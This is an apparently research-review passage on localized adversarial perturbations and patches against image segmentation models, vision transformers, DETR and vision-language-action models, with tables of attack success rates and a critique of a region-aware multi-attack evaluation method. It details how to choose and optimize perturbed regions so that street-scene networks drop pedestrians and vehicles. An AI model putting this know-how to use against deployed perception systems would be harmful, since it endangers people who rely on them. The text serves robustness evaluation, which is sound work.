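Nakka and Salzmann designed their experiments to isolate the effect of a perturbation on predictions elsewhere in the image. On street scenes from Cityscapes, the attacker could change only pixels of static classes, such as road, building and sky, and tried to make the network relabel all people and vehicles as the nearest background class. The mask M and the fooling region F therefore never overlapped. The attack also aimed to preserve the labels of all other pixels, and more than 98% of them stayed the same. When the attack succeeds, the predicted label map shows a plausible street without people or vehicles.

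The study compared five networks. FCN is a plain convolutional network without a module for context, while DRN uses dilated convolutions and PSPNet uses pooling. PSANet links each position to all the others with learned weights, and DANet uses attention. Even faint changes worked when the attacker could alter the entire background. With ε = 0.01, less than three of the 255 steps between colour levels, the attack made PSPNet and PSANet assign the chosen label to 85% of the target pixels, compared with 29% for FCN.

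But many of those background pixels touch the cars, so the result doesn't show how far from the perturbed pixels predictions can change. Nakka and Salzmann then allowed changes only to pixels at least a given distance from any person or vehicle, in images of 512 by 1,024 pixels. The table gives the share of target pixels that received the chosen label.

| Network | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
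|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

The attack stopped once it reached 90%, so entries of 90% reflect the stopping rule. Requiring one particular wrong label also leaves out pixels that changed to a different wrong label. The supplement to the Nakka and Salzmann preprint reports that, at 100 pixels, 97% of target pixels in PSANet and 86% in PSPNet changed to some other label, but still 0% in FCN.

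These perturbations were strong. The budget was ε = 0.5, and at 100 pixels the largest change in an image averaged between 0.25 and 0.44 of the full range, depending on the network. By comparison, a budget of 16/255 is about 0.06. The distance results therefore show that strong local changes can damage predictions far away, but we can't assume that faint changes would reach as far. A second attack limited the combined size of all the changes instead of the largest one. It had 66% success on PSANet at 100 pixels. For PSPNet, the main text gives 23% and the supplement 56%, so we don't rely on that result.

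Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to such attacks, because the context that improves their accuracy also spreads the perturbation. Their results support the role of context better than the link to accuracy. DRN had a slightly lower clean mIoU than FCN, 64% against 66%, and was still easier to attack. The supplement also includes U-Net, an older design that gathers context by shrinking the image and enlarging it again. Their version had a clean mIoU of only 33.7%, yet the attack succeeded on 60% of its target pixels from 100 pixels away. An inaccurate network can evidently still be vulnerable if it combines information over long distances.

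### Choosing where to perturb

An attacker who can change only a few places has to find the ones that matter most. Nakka and Salzmann divide the background into T tiles with masks M₁ to M_T, each 60 by 120 pixels on Cityscapes, and minimize

λ₂ · Σₜ ‖Mₜ·δ‖ + λ₁ · ‖δ‖² + attack loss

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the attack loss is low when the target pixels have the chosen label and the others keep theirs. The first term is a group sparsity penalty. Because the norm of each tile is not squared, even a tiny change to an untouched tile adds λ₂ times its size to the objective. Changing a tile is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the attack loss faster than it raises the penalty. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so it would shrink the changes in every tile but leave most of them slightly altered.

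The search first optimizes the perturbation with a large λ₂ and ranks the tiles by how much they changed. It then keeps only the highest-ranked tiles, sets λ₂ to zero and optimizes the perturbation again. When the attack could change 5% of the background pixels, PSANet assigned the chosen label to 44% of the target pixels, PSPNet and DANet each to 21%, and FCN to 1%. When it could change 25%, the figures were 78% for PSANet and 12% for FCN.

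A perturbation like this is made for one image. To find out whether a single pattern could work on many images, Nakka and Salzmann trained one on 100 Cityscapes images and tested it on 400 others. The pattern occupied a rectangle at the centre of each image and could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. They call it a patch, although a true adversarial patch has no such limit. The fooling region was now the whole image, and any change of label counted as a success.

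| Network | 1% of the image | 2.3% | 4% | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2% | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| DRN | 3% | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| DANet | 4% | 10% | 15% | 42% |
| PSPNet | 3% | 11% | 27% | 83% |
| PSANet | 37% | 60% | 70% | 90% |

Some of the changed labels lie inside the rectangle. This matters most for FCN, where the visible damage hardly spread beyond it. In PSANet, a rectangle covering 2.3% of the image changed 60% of the labels, so nearly all the changed labels were outside it. PSPNet was fairly stable for rectangles up to 2.3% of the image, but a 9% rectangle changed most of its labels, so a test at one size could make it look either robust or fragile. FCN's advantage was less consistent on PASCAL VOC, where the smallest rectangle changed 6% of its labels and 4% of PSANet's.

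Nakka and Salzmann tried sampling positions from all over the image while learning the pattern, but the training was unstable, so they went back to fixed positions. The results in the table are for a pattern at the centre of the image, and a different position could cause more damage.

A newer experiment uses a true adversarial patch. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) trained a 200-by-200-pixel patch for each of seven models and placed it at the centre of Cityscapes images, covering about 1.9% of each image. SegFormer, the only transformer, had an mIoU of 0.81 with a patch of random noise and 0.45 with the trained patch. The three PIDNet models, which are CNNs, lost between 0.09 and 0.13 mIoU.

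Shekhar and colleagues conclude that patch damage is local in CNNs and spreads in transformers, but one of their own CNNs, BiSeNetV2, fits this poorly. Its mIoU fell from 0.68 to 0.30, a larger drop than SegFormer's, and errors under such a small patch are unlikely to explain it. Knowing whether a network uses convolutions or attention therefore does not seem enough to predict how far damage will spread. Their transfer test also shows that testing a model with a patch made for a different one can miss how vulnerable it is. No patch lowered the mIoU of a model it was not made for by more than 0.003, even when a patch made for that model did severe damage.

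### Attention in image classifiers

Comparisons between CNNs and transformers are often unfair because the models differ in size and training as well as design. To avoid this, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained two CNNs with the same settings as two transformers of similar size and accuracy. They then replaced one of each image's 196 tiles, or 0.5% of its area, with an adversarial patch. Among images that DeiT-small, a transformer, and ResNet-50, its matching CNN, had both classified correctly, the patch caused DeiT-small to misclassify 61.5% and ResNet-50 to misclassify 30.6%. With four patches, the rates were 100% and 87.2%.

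Unlike adversarial changes, ordinary damage affected the transformer less than the CNN. Noise, blur and similar defects in 96 randomly chosen tiles caused the transformer to fail on 7.4% of images and the CNN on 18.2%. Attention weights can explain both results, since a transformer can give a useless tile a low weight, but an attacker can design a tile that gets a high one. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues report the same contrast for segmentation models.

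Gradient measurements, which indicate how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel, fit this explanation, though the effect is modest. In DeiT-small, a patch covering 0.5% of the image accounted for 1.98% of the total gradient, about four times its share of the area, compared with 0.42% in ResNet-50. Most of DeiT-small's sensitivity was still to the object itself.

Changing the architecture gives stronger evidence. Mixer, a network that cuts images into the same tiles but mixes them with fixed learned weights instead of attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to that of ResNet-50. Information can cross the whole image in Mixer too, but the attacker cannot change the mixing weights. Swin, a transformer that computes attention only among tiles within a local window, was about as robust as the CNNs. Dividing the attention scores by a temperature above 1 makes the weights more even. When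 Gu, Tresp and Qin did this in DeiT, the model became harder to fool and lost little accuracy. In the example with 196 tiles, a temperature of 2 would reduce the attacker's weight from 94% to about 22%.

They qualify the claim that transformers are weaker. The attack worked best when the patch covered exactly one tile. When they placed the patch at random, so that it usually overlapped several tiles, the fooling rate for DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. Training also matters. A small ResNet had a fooling rate of 51.3% when they standardized its weights in training, and 71.1% when they also normalized its features in groups. That difference is as large as many of the gaps between architectures, so researchers who compare models trained in different ways can easily mistake an effect of training for an effect of architecture.

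### Why ordinary attacks miss the attention weights

When a token changes, it contributes a different value to the attention layer's output and also shifts the attention weights. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) measured the gradient through both the values and the weights, and found that in most layers the part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller. A gradient-based attack such as PGD therefore treats the weights as nearly constant and may not exploit them at all.

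Because of the softmax, the gradient can greatly underestimate how much an attacker could gain. The slope of a weight α with respect to its own score is α(1 − α), which is close to zero when α is near 0 or 1. For the tile with a weight of 0.5%, the slope is about 0.005. Based on that slope alone, raising the score by 8 would increase the weight to less than 5%, but the weight actually rises to 94%.

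Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a second objective, which directly raises the patch's scores before the softmax. One version raises them for all queries, and another only for the class token, an extra token that collects the evidence for the final label. The team placed a 16 by 16 patch in the top left corner of 1,000 images and ran each attack for 250 rounds. The table shows the accuracy that remained. With momentum, each round also uses the gradients from earlier rounds. The last column shows results for the class token version.

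| Model | No attack | PGD | PGD with momentum | Momentum and attention objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 82.0% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

Momentum alone accounted for much of the attack's improvement over plain PGD, especially against DeiT-B, so the attention objective explains only part of it. Under plain PGD, the DeiT-B model for larger images looked slightly more robust than ResNet-50, but under the stronger search with momentum it looked clearly less robust.

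The position of the patch also affects how transformers compare with ResNet-50. Lovisotto and colleagues found that every transformer they tested was weaker than ResNet-50 when the patch was in the corner, but this does not hold at the centre. Moving the patch there reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1%, while most transformers changed little. The DeiT-B model that takes larger images kept at least 42.3%, more than ResNet-50, although its patch covered only 0.17% of the image.

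Their clearest evidence that a patch can change predictions elsewhere comes from DETR, an object detector that passes features from a CNN to a transformer. They put a 64 by 64 patch near the top left corner, covering less than 0.64% of the image, and excluded objects and detections that lay mostly under it, so that the score reflected errors in the rest of the image. In one version of DETR, mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, fell from 54.41 to 31.76 when they optimized the patch with an ordinary loss, and to 2.07 when they added the attention objective.

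DETR's transformer receives at least 625 tokens. To see how the patch's effect spread, they then replaced only the token at the patch's position with the same token from the clean image. The score rose from 2.07 to 48.85, so most of the effect had passed through that token. For the patch made with the ordinary loss, the same replacement raised the score only from 31.76 to 33.35, so that patch must have worked mainly through other tokens.

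### Newer architectures and vision-language models

Some newer designs carry information across the image without attention. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) examines VMamba, which scans the tiles in sequence. It reports that VMamba is more robust than transformers under both whole-image and tile-based attacks, even though its receptive field is broader than Swin's. It also finds that the gradient of one of VMamba's parameters is hard to estimate during an attack. Attacks suited to attention layers greatly reduced the accuracy of transformers, so part of VMamba's advantage may come from being tested with attacks that do not suit it.

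*Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made to fool CNN object detectors also affect transformer classifiers. This seems to conflict with the finding that patches made for one segmentation model almost completely fail to fool others. But the study leaves a comparison with random-noise patches to future work, so some of the effect may come from covering part of the image.

Segmentation models that respond to prompts have a different weak point. In SAM 3, a presence token determines once for the whole image whether the requested object is there. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) attacks this decision. If the decision is wrong, an attacker doesn't need to change each pixel's label separately. A localized attack could in principle exploit the same weakness, but success with a universal perturbation doesn't show that perturbing one small region would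 be enough.

Models that combine vision and language usually turn image tiles into tokens and process them together with the text tokens. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that vision-language-action models, which control robots, produce their next movement from this combined sequence. It attacks them with patches that may appear anywhere in the camera image. Because the output is a movement of the whole robot, it has no unperturbed region in which to measure the damage. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) describes patch attacks on general vision-language models as previously unexplored. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier attacks wasted their perturbation budget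 by choosing regions at random, and uses attention to decide which regions to perturb and in what order. This work is too recent to show whether damage spreads further in such models than in DETR or PSANet.

### Remote damage and the worst case

The experiments with separate M and F show that changing pixels in one place can change most of the labels in another, so a tester who checks only the perturbed region will miss much of the damage. The experiments do not establish how much more damage a better attack could do, and one result shows directly that the search did not find the worst case.

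Enlarging a mask gives an attacker more perturbations to choose from, so the highest possible success rate cannot fall. When Nakka and Salzmann applied their tile selection to PSANet on PASCAL VOC, the attack's success rate was 80% with 10% of the background pixels and 68% with 25%. Both masks came from the same ranking of tiles, so the larger one contained the smaller, and a success rate of at least 80% must have been possible with it too. The penalty on large changes may explain part of the drop, but either way 68% understates the damage possible with the larger mask.

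The 0% for FCN at 100 pixels would guarantee that no attack works from that distance only if the network's receptive field ended before it. Otherwise, it means only that 100 rounds of PGD found no successful attack while also trying to preserve the labels elsewhere. The same search succeeded on PSPNet and PSANet, so it is plausible that FCN is much harder to attack from a distance.

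## Region-aware multi-attack analysis

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues designed region-aware multi-attack analysis to find pixels that one localized attack leaves correct but another could make wrong. A tester attacks the same square of an image several times, each time targeting only the pixels that every earlier attack left correct. In the final score, a pixel counts as an error if it was wrong under any of the attacks.

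The paper calls the attacked square a "patch", but the perturbations stay within a budget ε, so the results do not cover adversarial patches.

### Attacks on the road, the sky and the cars

The argument for repeated attacks starts from two demonstrations on street scenes. In one, the attacker controls a 100 × 100 pixel square at the centre of the image, with ε = 32/255, and attacks the road, the sky and the cars in separate runs. Each run damages a different part of the label map. Another run against all classes at once gives nearly the same result as the attack on the road. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues suggest this is because the model labels most of the image as road.

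Their explanation fits how PGD searches. If an image has 30 road pixels for every car pixel and each contributes about equally to the gradient, the road contributes about 30 times as much as the cars. Where attacking the road and attacking the cars require opposite changes to a pixel value, PGD therefore makes the change that damages the road. The demonstration does not include a loss that gives each class the same total weight, which would show how much of the effect comes from class size.

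The other demonstration stays within a single class. The fooling region F starts as all the pixels whose true label is "car", and an attack changes the predicted labels of only some of them. The team removes those pixels from F and attacks again. This second attack reaches car pixels that the first missed, and a third reaches more. They conclude that already misclassified pixels can hinder the search for new ones. That is plausible, but rerunning the attack from a different random start, with all the car pixels still in F, might also have reached some new ones.

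Neither demonstration shows why a single attack falls short. Attacking some pixels may conflict with attacking others, so that no perturbation within ε makes the model misclassify both the road and the cars. Or such a perturbation may exist, but the search failed to find it. How to interpret the final score depends heavily on which explanation is correct.

### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm takes a model, an image, its true labels and a number of attacks. The mask M, the budget ε and the number of steps are settings of the attack. The numbering below matches the line numbers in the published algorithm, but the symbols are simpler.

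1. Run the clean image through the model and take the highest-scoring class at each pixel.
2. Copy these labels into a cumulative output, O.
3. Make a grid K with a one at every pixel where O is correct and a zero elsewhere.
4. Set the fooling region F to K.
5. Repeat lines 6 to 12 once for each attack.
6. Set F to F·K, which removes every pixel that is no longer in K.
7. Starting from the clean image, run a localized attack through M that tries to make the pixels in F wrong.
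8. Run the perturbed image through the model to get a new set of labels, A.
9. Make a grid R with a one at every pixel where A is correct.
10. Set W to (1 − R)·K. These are the newly wrong pixels, which were correct until this attack.
11. Set K to R·K, so that a pixel stays in K only if it was also correct under this attack.
12. Update the cumulative output: O ← K·O + W·A.
13. End the loop.
14. Compare O with the true labels and compute the score.

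Line 7 can use any localized attack. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues use repeated steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, as in PGD. The step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so removing pixels from F doesn't make the steps smaller. If only 1,000 pixels are left in F, the attack uses the whole budget on them.

Every attack starts again from the clean image, so the perturbations never add up to more than ε. However, line 7 does not keep the pixels from earlier attacks wrong, so they can return to their correct labels. Masked cross-entropy, one of the losses in SEA, also ignores pixels that are already wrong, but it does so at each step of a single search and includes a pixel again if its label becomes correct. It is therefore still used to find one damaging perturbation, whereas region-aware analysis collects several.

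To see the difference, suppose an image has six pixels outside the attacked square, each belonging to class 1 (road), 2 (car) or 3 (sky). The true labels are 1 1 1 2 2 3. On the clean image the model predicts 1 1 1 2 1 3, so it already mistakes pixel 5, part of a car, for road. Three attacks might then give the following results.

| Attack | Pixels in F | Labels on the attacked image | Correct on that image | Newly wrong | Correct in the cumulative output |
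|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 2 2 1 2 1 3 | 3 of 6 | 1, 2 | 3 of 6 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 6 | 1 1 2 1 2 3 | 4 of 6 | 3, 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 1 1 2 1 1 | 4 of 6 | 6 | 0 of 6 |

During attack 2, the model labels pixels 1 and 2 correctly again, and pixel 5 correctly for the only time. Neither change affects the score, because line 11 never adds a pixel back to K. The cumulative accuracy ends at zero, although the model labels at least half of the pixels correctly on every image.

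Line 12 has a flaw as printed. A pixel that was already wrong before the current attack belongs to neither K nor W, so both terms are zero and its label in O becomes 0. The paper numbers its classes from 1, so a 0 always counts as wrong and the accuracy is still correct. But software for Cityscapes often numbers the classes from 0, with road as class 0. In such software, the line would turn road pixels that an earlier attack had made wrong back into correct ones. In the example, the accuracy after attack 2 would be 3/6 instead of 1/6. The update O ← (1 − W)·O + W·A avoids the problem and keeps each pixel's first wrong label, as the paper's description of the method requires.

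The order of the perturbed images can change the mIoU of the cumulative output O, but not its accuracy. Accuracy depends only on whether a pixel is wrong, while mIoU also depends on which wrong label it has, and O keeps each pixel's first wrong label. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues remark that their metrics need no significant changes to work with mIoU, which isn't quite true for the cumulative output.

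### The tests on street scenes

The study covers 14 pretrained segmentation models from seven families: BiSeNet, DDRNet, DeepLabV3, ICNet, PIDNet, PSPNet and SegFormer. All are fast enough for many real-time uses. SegFormer, in sizes B0 and B1, is the only transformer family. In their April 2025 preprint, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues plot adversarial results for ten of the 14 models.

The team used the 500 images in the Cityscapes validation set, which measure 1,024 by 2,048 pixels. They reduced the images to save computation but do not state the new size. They cite Nakka and Salzmann for this step, who used 512 by 1,024. At that size, a square of 100 by 100 pixels covers 1.9% of the image and one of 200 by 200 covers 7.6%. At the original size, they would cover 0.5% and 1.9%. Without the new size, we can't directly compare the results with those of other studies that report the attacked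 area as a share of the image.

The score counts only pixels outside the attacked square. To compare models with different clean accuracies, the team also computes the relative corruption error (RCE), the share of clean accuracy that the attacks remove:

RCE = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

Both accuracies are measured outside the square. In the six-pixel example, the clean accuracy is 5/6, and the RCE is 0.4 after one attack, 0.8 after two and 1 after three.

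The paper's formula for accuracy gives every pixel in the scored area the same weight, but its table of clean scores is headed "MAcc", a common abbreviation for accuracy averaged over classes. The clean scores range from 70.6% to 83.2%. Good segmentation models usually label more than 90% of Cityscapes pixels correctly, so these scores look more like class averages. If the adversarial scores are also class averages, a rare class such as riders counts as much as the road, and an accuracy of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of the pixels are correct.

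The study has one main comparison and three tests that vary a single setting.

| Test | Square | ε | Attacks | Steps per attack | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of models | 100 and 200 pixels wide, centre | 16/255 and 32/255 | 3 | 50 | SegFormer-B1 falls from 0.73 to 0.25 and 0.17 with the smaller square |
| Number of attacks | 200 pixels wide, centre | 16/255 | 1 to 5 | 50 | RCE of the SegFormer models rises from about 0.6 to about 0.95 |
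| Number of steps | 200 pixels wide, centre | 16/255 | 3 | 20 to 250 | RCE is still rising at the highest step counts |
| Position | 200 pixels wide, centre and bottom left | 16/255 | not stated | not stated | RCE differs by about 0.05 for BiSeNet-R101 and 0.06 for PSPNet, and less for SegFormer |

In the main comparison, SegFormer-B1's accuracy is 0.25 at the smaller budget and 0.17 when the budget is doubled, which correspond to RCEs of about 0.66 and 0.77. The smaller budget already causes most of the accuracy loss. Several convolutional models keep much more of their accuracy, notably DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone, but PSPNet loses a lot when the square is 200 pixels wide.

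Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute the contrast to attention and PSPNet's weakness to a similar use of wide context. Two sizes of one transformer are a narrow basis for a claim about transformers in general. The team is more careful about this in the journal version than in the preprint, and mostly limits its conclusions to the models it tested.

Additional attacks cause the largest further losses in the SegFormer models and PSPNet. The SegFormer models keep about 40% of their clean accuracy after one attack and about 5% after five, as measured by the cumulative score.

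More steps per attack also raise the error. The preprint plots the error at 20, 50, 100, 200 and 250 steps, and it is higher at 200 and 250 than at 50. The team still considers 50 steps enough for consistent comparisons between models, because computing gradients on large images takes a lot of computation. Three attacks of 50 steps on 500 images take 75,000 gradient computations for each model and setting, and 250 steps would take 375,000. Using 50 steps is reasonable for ranking these models if their order stays the same as the step count rises, but a longer search would probably lower the accuracies of 0.25 and 0.17.

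Moving the square from the centre to the bottom left corner changes SegFormer's error very little. The team concludes that an attacker can damage such models from many places. The evidence comes from only two positions, and if the attacks remove nearly all of the accuracy from either one, the difference in error will be small even if one position is much easier to attack from. Repeating the test with a single attack or a smaller ε would show whether position really has little effect.

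### What the score measures

For a precise reading of the score, take one image and plain pixel accuracy. Let C be the set of pixels outside the square that the model labels correctly on the clean image, and let Wₖ be the pixels of C that attack k makes wrong. The damage done by attack k alone is |Wₖ|/|C|, where the bars mean the number of pixels. After n attacks, the method reports

Uₙ = |W₁ ∪ W₂ ∪ … ∪ Wₙ| / |C|

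Uₙ is usually larger than the damage done by any one of the n attacks. It is a lower-bound estimate of the separate damage P, the share of C that is vulnerable to some perturbation in the square. Computing P exactly could require a separate search for each pixel, and a 512 by 1,024 image has 524,288 pixels. Grouping the remaining pixels into one fooling region per round makes the estimate feasible to compute.

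Even if a round adds no new pixels, those still in K may be vulnerable, because a search that fails against a large group could still succeed against one of its members.

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues state that the cumulative output does not come from a single perturbed image. They accurately describe it as evidence about the worst case for "each pixel". In the preprint's conclusion, they had called the method "a more realistic assessment" of robustness, but they rightly dropped that phrase from the journal version.

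The accuracies of 0.25 and 0.17 in the main comparison are also cumulative scores from three attacks. SegFormer-B1's accuracy on each of the three attacked images must have been at least that high and may have been much higher. The test of one to five attacks gives a rough idea of the possible gap, since the first attack alone reaches an RCE of about 0.6 and the union of all five reaches about 0.95. Choosing the most damaging of the five for each image would give an average somewhere between those values, but the published results do not show where.

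One of the paper's illustrations suggests that the reason the first attack misses damage varies between models. For a SegFormer model, successive attacks damage different classes, as one would expect if the pixels compete. For PSPNet, the third attack affects the entire image, doing far more damage in a single perturbed image than the earlier attacks did. Competition cannot explain why the first attack did so little, because this more harmful perturbation was available from the start and the search missed it. In this case, region-aware analysis improved the estimate of the per-image worst case as well as the union, but the cumulative score alone doesn't separate the two effects.

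### What the rise from one to five attacks shows

Uₙ cannot fall as n grows, because a pixel never leaves the union. Even repeated random-noise attacks would sometimes raise it. So the increase with the number of attacks is not by itself evidence that updating the fooling region works.

The union of pixels that at least one attack makes wrong can grow quickly even without region updates. Suppose each attack makes a random 60% of the pixels wrong, independently of the other attacks. The share still correct after n attacks is 0.4ⁿ, so the union reaches 84% after two attacks and 99% after five. If each attack made only 45% of the pixels wrong, the union would reach 95% after five, the level that Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues report.

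Real attacks are not independent in this way, because repeated runs with the same fooling region tend to cause errors at many of the same pixels. The union of these errors should therefore grow more slowly than in the calculation, but how much more slowly is unknown, and the value of the region updates depends on it. The updates would add little if five ordinary restarts reached an RCE of 0.93, but would explain most of the rise if those restarts reached only 0.65.

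### When a safety analyst would want the union

Suppose a safety analyst is assessing a driving system that brakes when it sees a pedestrian in the lane ahead. An attacker targeting that lane has no reason to change the labels of the sky or buildings, so overall accuracy on an image under a general attack is a poor measure of the danger. A map of the union shows whether any attack tried so far has changed labels in the lane, and the analyst can then examine those places more closely.

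A driving system needs to recognise objects, and a few wrong pixels rarely hide one, so a union over pixels can overstate the threat. Suppose that one attack relabels the left half of a car and another relabels the right half. The union marks the entire car as wrong, but each attack leaves half of it correctly labelled. Whether an attacker can hide the car depends on how much of it a single perturbation can change. To measure this, the tester can set F to the pixels of that car and keep the most damaging single result. Repeating this for every object gives a union over objects, which is a much better guide than a union over pixels to which objects an attacker could hide.

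The union and the per-image worst case can also rank models differently. Suppose that three attacks on model A all make the same 60% of an image's pixels wrong, and that three attacks on model B each make 30% wrong, with no overlap. Model B looks worse by the union, with 90% of pixels wrong compared with 60% for model A, but better by the per-image worst case, with 30% wrong compared with 60%.

For the same reason, a cumulative accuracy does not belong in a table next to accuracies from SEA or other single-image evaluations. It can look like the result of a stronger attack when it actually measures something different. Reporting both kinds of accuracy would take almost no extra work, since the algorithm already produces the perturbed images and their labels in lines 7 and 8. The tester only has to save each image's accuracy before merging the labels.

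### Missing controls

The most useful missing comparison is between region-aware analysis and the same number of ordinary attacks. Five 50-step attacks need 250 gradient computations per image. A fair control would run five such attacks from different random starting points, all with the original fooling region, and compute the union in the same way. Random starts are essential because an attack that always begins with no perturbation and has no other randomness would produce the same result each time. The paper does not state how its attacks start.

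Another control would remove the same number of pixels from F in each round, chosen at random. Any change to F alters the path of the search and may lead to new errors by chance, much as a restart does. If removing random pixels worked as well as removing the wrong ones, there would be much less reason to think that wrong pixels hinder the search.

A single run of 250 steps would also take as much computation as five runs of 50. The test of step counts doesn't compare them, because it always uses three attacks. Nor does it show whether additional attacks help less when each attack runs for longer. They might well help less, at least for models like PSPNet, where a better single perturbation existed.

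Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also leave the base attack underspecified. They define the loss only as one that concentrates on the fooling region, with cross-entropy as an example from classification, and do not give the step size α. If the attack used plain cross-entropy, pixels that are already misclassified would dominate its gradient, and removing them between rounds would partly correct this weakness of the loss. Using the losses from SEA would address it within each run, so the error after one round would probably be higher and later rounds would add less.

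Nakka and Salzmann had already left finished pixels out of the loss in a localized attack, ignoring any pixel that had its intended label with a confidence of at least 0.3. Otherwise, the many pixels whose labels they wanted to preserve could dominate the search. Their rule applies within a single run, so it would be a natural baseline for a method that removes pixels only between runs.

A better base attack could also change the comparison between architectures. Ordinary gradient attacks can miss the damage an attacker can do by raising attention weights, so SegFormer may be more vulnerable than the results suggest. DeepLabV3 may look robust partly because 50 steps of a generic attack are too few to find the perturbations that harm it. Neither possibility makes the reported contrast unlikely, but its measured size depends on an attack that nobody has shown to be equally effective against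 both kinds of model.

It is also unclear how far the results generalize, because all the adversarial tests use one set of street scenes and keep the attacked square at the centre, except in the corner test. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues treat the centre as the worst position for convolutional models, because a perturbation there can reach the largest part of the output, but they did not search for the most damaging position. They average their tests with natural corruptions, such as snow and noise, over five random seeds, but report no repeated runs or error ranges for the adversarial tests, so small differences such as the 0.05 between centre and corner are hard to judge.

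None of the models had adversarial training or any other defence against attacks, yet the choice of attack matters most for defended models. Whole-image studies found that weak attacks can make these models look far more robust than they are. Region-aware analysis might be especially useful for them, because each attack tends to leave many pixels correct for the next round. But it might also combine many small, unrelated errors into a large union, even though none of them would threaten a real system.

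As of December 2026, no published follow-up or reply appears to have run these controls. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues reuse the five-attack version of the score in the same paper to compare combinations of models, but this doesn't test the score itself.

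## Searching over the position, size and shape of a patch

Every localized result so far depends on where the tester put the mask, and most of the tests used only one or two places. A square s pixels wide fits into an image of height H and width W in

(H − s + 1) · (W − s + 1)

different positions. For a 50-pixel square in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, that makes 175² = 30,625. A 100-pixel square fits into a full-size Cityscapes image in 925 × 1,949 = 1,802,825 positions. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues ran three attacks of 50 steps with such a square at the centre. Doing the same at every position would take about 270 million gradient steps for a single image, some 3,600 times as many as all 500 images need with the square in one place.

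An attacker may also use several patches. Two 50-pixel squares can be placed in the smaller image in about 469 million ways, including those where the squares overlap. For each arrangement, the attacker still has to find the colours, which means choosing 7,500 separate values for each square.

Size is easier to deal with, at least in theory. Enlarging a mask cannot lower the highest possible success rate, so a tester who wants the worst case over all squares up to 50 pixels wide only needs to search the 50-pixel ones. That search also covers any irregular shape that fits inside the square. Shape matters when the limit is on the patch's area, because the attacker can then spread the same number of pixels over different parts of the image.

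### Two fixed patches at thousands of positions

One way to make the search feasible is to keep the patch's content fixed and vary only its position. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, used patches from ImageNet-Patch, a public set of ten. Each is 50 pixels wide and was optimized to make classifiers predict one particular object, such as a plate or a guitar. Kimhi and colleagues also shrank the patches to 25 and 10 pixels. They pasted them at every second pixel across and down photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 object classes, and recorded the label and confidence ResNet-50 gave each time. They call the resulting dataset PatchMap.

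The table gives the share of correctly classified images whose label changed, whatever the new label was.

| Patch | Best position for each image | Random position | Fixed position | Guided by segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50 pixels | 84% | 39% | 32% | 46% |
| Plate, 25 pixels | 79% | 19% | 15% | 21% |
| Guitar, 50 pixels | 94% | 32% | 27% | 36% |
| Guitar, 25 pixels | 82% | 19% | 16% | 22% |

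A tester who put the larger Plate patch in one random place would conclude that ResNet-50 resists it on 61% of images, but on 84% of images at least one position defeats the model. This per-image worst case means that the model can be robust to 50-pixel patches in general on at most 16% of the images. The true share may be much lower, because a patch designed for a particular image could succeed on images where Plate fails in every position.

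Position matters more for the smaller patches. Halving the width of Plate halves its success at random positions but lowers its success at the best position by only five points. The choice of position also changes which patch looks more dangerous, since Plate succeeds more often than Guitar at a random position but less often at the best one.

The fixed rule uses the best of four preset offsets from the centre of the image. The guided rule uses a segmentation model, which estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to an object rather than the background. Kimhi and colleagues add up these probabilities inside the square and choose the position with the highest total, without any access to the classifier under attack. They report an average advantage of 8 points over random placement, but the average for the larger Plate patch across the six classifiers in their journal table is 5 points.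 On ResNet-50, the rule gains 7 of the 45 points that separate a random position from the best one. They observe that the most vulnerable places usually lie on the object, but that much of the object is not especially vulnerable, as in a picture of a dog, where the head matters more than the rest.

To describe how widely a patch works, Kimhi and colleagues define a measure called ASR_q. For image i, let rᵢ be the share of positions at which the patch changes the label. Then, for N correctly classified images,

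ASR_q = (1/N) · Σ [rᵢ > q]

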